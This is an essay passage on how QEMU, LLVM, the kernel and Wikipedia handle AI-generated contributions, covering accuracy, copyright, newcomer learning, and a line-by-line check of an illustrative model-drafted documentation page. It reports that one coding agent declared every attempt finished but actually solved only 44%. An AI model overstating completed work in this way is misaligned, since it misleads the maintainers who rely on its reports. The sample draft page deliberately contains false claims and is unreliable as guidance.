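Yet Wikipedia tightened its rules over the same period. In 2023 its editors considered a ban too harsh. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that by March 2026, administrative complaints about model-written text were overwhelming them. Although the models had improved, the editors had much more text to check.

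The difference between code and prose probably explains much of this divergence. Peter Maydell, a QEMU developer, pointed out in reply to Bonzini that code at least has to compile and pass tests, whereas for documentation "the only guardrails are human eyeballs". The same is true of an encyclopedia. Better models reduce the work of accepting code because tests can scale with the number of patches, but someone still has to check the sources of an article with forty citations, unless a tool can do it reliably.

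The Wikipedia information page gives text that is 90% right and 10% false as an example of what is unacceptable in an encyclopedia. That standard is still relevant because even Claude Fable 5.2 is wrong about 10% of the time when it answers hard questions from memory. A model with a search tool should do better on ordinary topics.

### What better models won't settle

Even a model that never made a factual error would leave two kinds of objection standing.

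Copyright is one concern, for two reasons. A model may reproduce somebody else's protected code without the contributor noticing, in which case the project has no right to publish it. Or the output may belong to nobody, so the project can't enforce its licence on that part. Bonzini thinks that the law is moving towards the view that model output can't be copyrighted, but that accidental copying remains an open question. QEMU's developers don't think attentive reviewers could prevent such copying, since nobody can recognise every piece of code ever written.

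In the United States, someone who registers a partly AI-generated work has to disclose which parts a person wrote. LPAR argues that if the kernel doesn't record this, nobody will be able to enforce the GPL, the licence that obliges companies to share their changes when they distribute Linux. This seems overstated, because people wrote much of the kernel before language models existed, and those parts remain protected. But missing records could make it harder to show who owns newer parts.

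The other objection is that model-written contributions can harm the community. LLVM forbids the use of AI on issues labelled "good first issue", small tasks meant to teach newcomers how the project works. Maintainers used to review almost any newcomer's patch, even a poor one, because the sender might become a long-term contributor. If the newcomer just passes the reviewer's comments to a model, they don't learn from the review. Better models add to the problem by leaving fewer easy tasks for people to learn from. Wikipedia similarly discourages model-written comments in its discussions, where editors want to know what other people think.

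The exceptions a rule should allow depend on the reason for the rule. Maydell noticed that Bonzini's draft would let individual maintainers allow AI-written core code. That makes sense if the rule is meant to limit reviewers' workload, since a maintainer can volunteer for extra work. But if it is meant to avoid having to remove copied code that other code depends on, one maintainer shouldn't be able to accept that risk for the whole project.

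Concerns about copyright and accuracy conflict most over documentation. Bonzini's draft lists documentation among the safer uses because a project can easily remove a page that turns out to infringe copyright. But it is among the riskier uses for accuracy, because no test will fail when an explanation is false. The draft therefore asks contributors to "strictly fact-check all technical details", but Maydell was still least enthusiastic about the documentation part.

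### The case for accepting it

Rules that restrict model-written text leave some material unwritten. Many functions have no documentation because the people who understand them are busy and dislike writing it. Bonzini wants a comment on every function in QEMU's Rust code and finds that a model produces good results more often than not, especially when it can read a human-written description of the file. Models could also use a project's tests to document how it behaves. Stack Exchange similarly experimented with drafted answers to reduce the number of questions that never get an answer.

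When a page is missing, many readers will ask a chatbot and get an unchecked answer in private, where nobody else can correct it. A reviewed page is better than that, even if a model wrote the first draft. Stack Overflow's argument that an AI answer adds nothing applies only if the person who posts it hasn't checked it. The publisher contributes the checking, and publishing an unchecked page is worse than publishing none, because readers will assume that somebody checked it.

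Models also help people who write in a second language. Michael Tsirkin, another QEMU developer, was "very enthusiastic" about getting more grammatical English in comments and documentation. Maydell agreed that a contributor could reasonably ask a model to correct a text's grammar or translate it, but was much less happy with having a model draft documentation from scratch. Wikipedia makes almost the same distinction between correcting or translating a text and drafting one.

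Copyediting and translation are easier to accept because somebody already knew, or had sourced, what the text should mean. The person who wrote the original can compare the two versions. Wikipedia's guideline still warns that a model asked for light edits may change a sentence so much that its sources no longer support it.

### Which check for which content?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends using the simplest mechanism that can detect each kind of error. If a program can find misspelled option names by comparing them with the source code, a person's time is better spent on claims that no program can check.

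| Content | Suitable check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code examples | Run them automatically and compare the results | An example may run without showing what the text claims |
| Names, options and default values | Generate them from the source code, or compare them with it | The description of what an option does |
| Claims about anything outside the project | Open the source and find the passage | The source may be wrong or out of date |
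| Reasons for a design | Ask someone who made the decision or knows why | People misremember |
| Warnings and limits | Have someone try to use the page | Situations that the person doesn't meet |

Acceptance also has to depend on the results. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change, from a gate, which stops it. A failing example should block publication of the page rather than only log a warning, which is easy to ignore.

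An agent's decision that it has finished is no substitute for an independent check. Jarmak describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of its attempts.

### A documentation page, checked line by line

Suppose a small Python library contains this function, which calls another function again if it fails:

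```python
def retry(func, attempts=3, wait=1.0):
    for i in range(attempts + 1):
        try:
            return func()
        except Exception:
            if i == attempts:
                raise
            time.sleep(wait)
```

The maintainer asks a model for a short documentation page and gets this draft:

> `retry(func, attempts=3, delay=1.0)`
>
> `retry` calls `func` again if it fails. `attempts` is the number of extra calls after the first. If every call fails, `retry` returns `None`. The delay is fixed to keep waiting times predictable. You can safely use `retry` for any web request, because the HTTP standard allows clients to repeat requests automatically.
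>
> For example, `retry(lambda: 42)` returns `42`.

The page is made up, but it contains the kinds of mistakes described in earlier sections. It reads well, and a tired reviewer could easily approve it.

| Statement in the draft | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The third option is `delay` | Compare with the source code | Its name is `wait` |
| `retry` returns `None` if every call fails | Run an example that always fails | It raises the last error |
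| `attempts` counts extra calls | Ask the author | The author meant three calls in total |
| Clients may repeat any web request | Open the HTTP standard | It warns against repeating some requests automatically |
| The fixed delay keeps waits predictable | Ask the author | It was just the simplest thing to write |

The draft's only example passes, but it shows almost nothing, because a version of `retry` that never retried would also return 42. Bonzini's proposed rule would expose this problem by requiring contributors to confirm that a regression test fails without the code it is meant to test. A better example would use a function that fails twice and then succeeds. A separate example is needed to expose the false claim about `None`, such as `retry(lambda: 1/0, attempts=1, wait=0)`, which ends in a division error.

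The statement about `attempts` is the most awkward. The model described the code correctly, since the loop can call the function four times with the default setting, and a test that counted the calls would match the page. But the author had intended three, so the code was wrong, and publishing the page would have made the bug official behaviour. Maydell argued that documentation should record what the developers intended because of this danger. That record is lost if a model derives the documentation from the code alone.

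To check the claim about web requests, the reviewer has to find the relevant passage in the standard, not just confirm that the standard exists. Under that passage, clients should not automatically repeat requests such as POST unless they know that doing so is harmless. If a POST request places an order, a reader who trusted the draft could pay for it twice.

Even after all these corrections, the page doesn't warn that the function catches every ordinary error, including those caused by mistakes in the reader's own code. Someone who misspells a variable name inside `func` will wait through all the repeated calls before seeing the error message. None of the checks in the second table covers this omission, because there is no statement to check. A colleague who tried to use the page might or might not run into the problem.

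The page can also become wrong later. The project can rerun the examples and compare the option names with almost no effort every time the code changes. But nobody will routinely reopen the HTTP standard or ask the author again, so the page should link to the exact passage in the standard and give the version of the library it describes. If the author has left and nobody else knows why the delay is fixed, the maintainer should delete the explanation.
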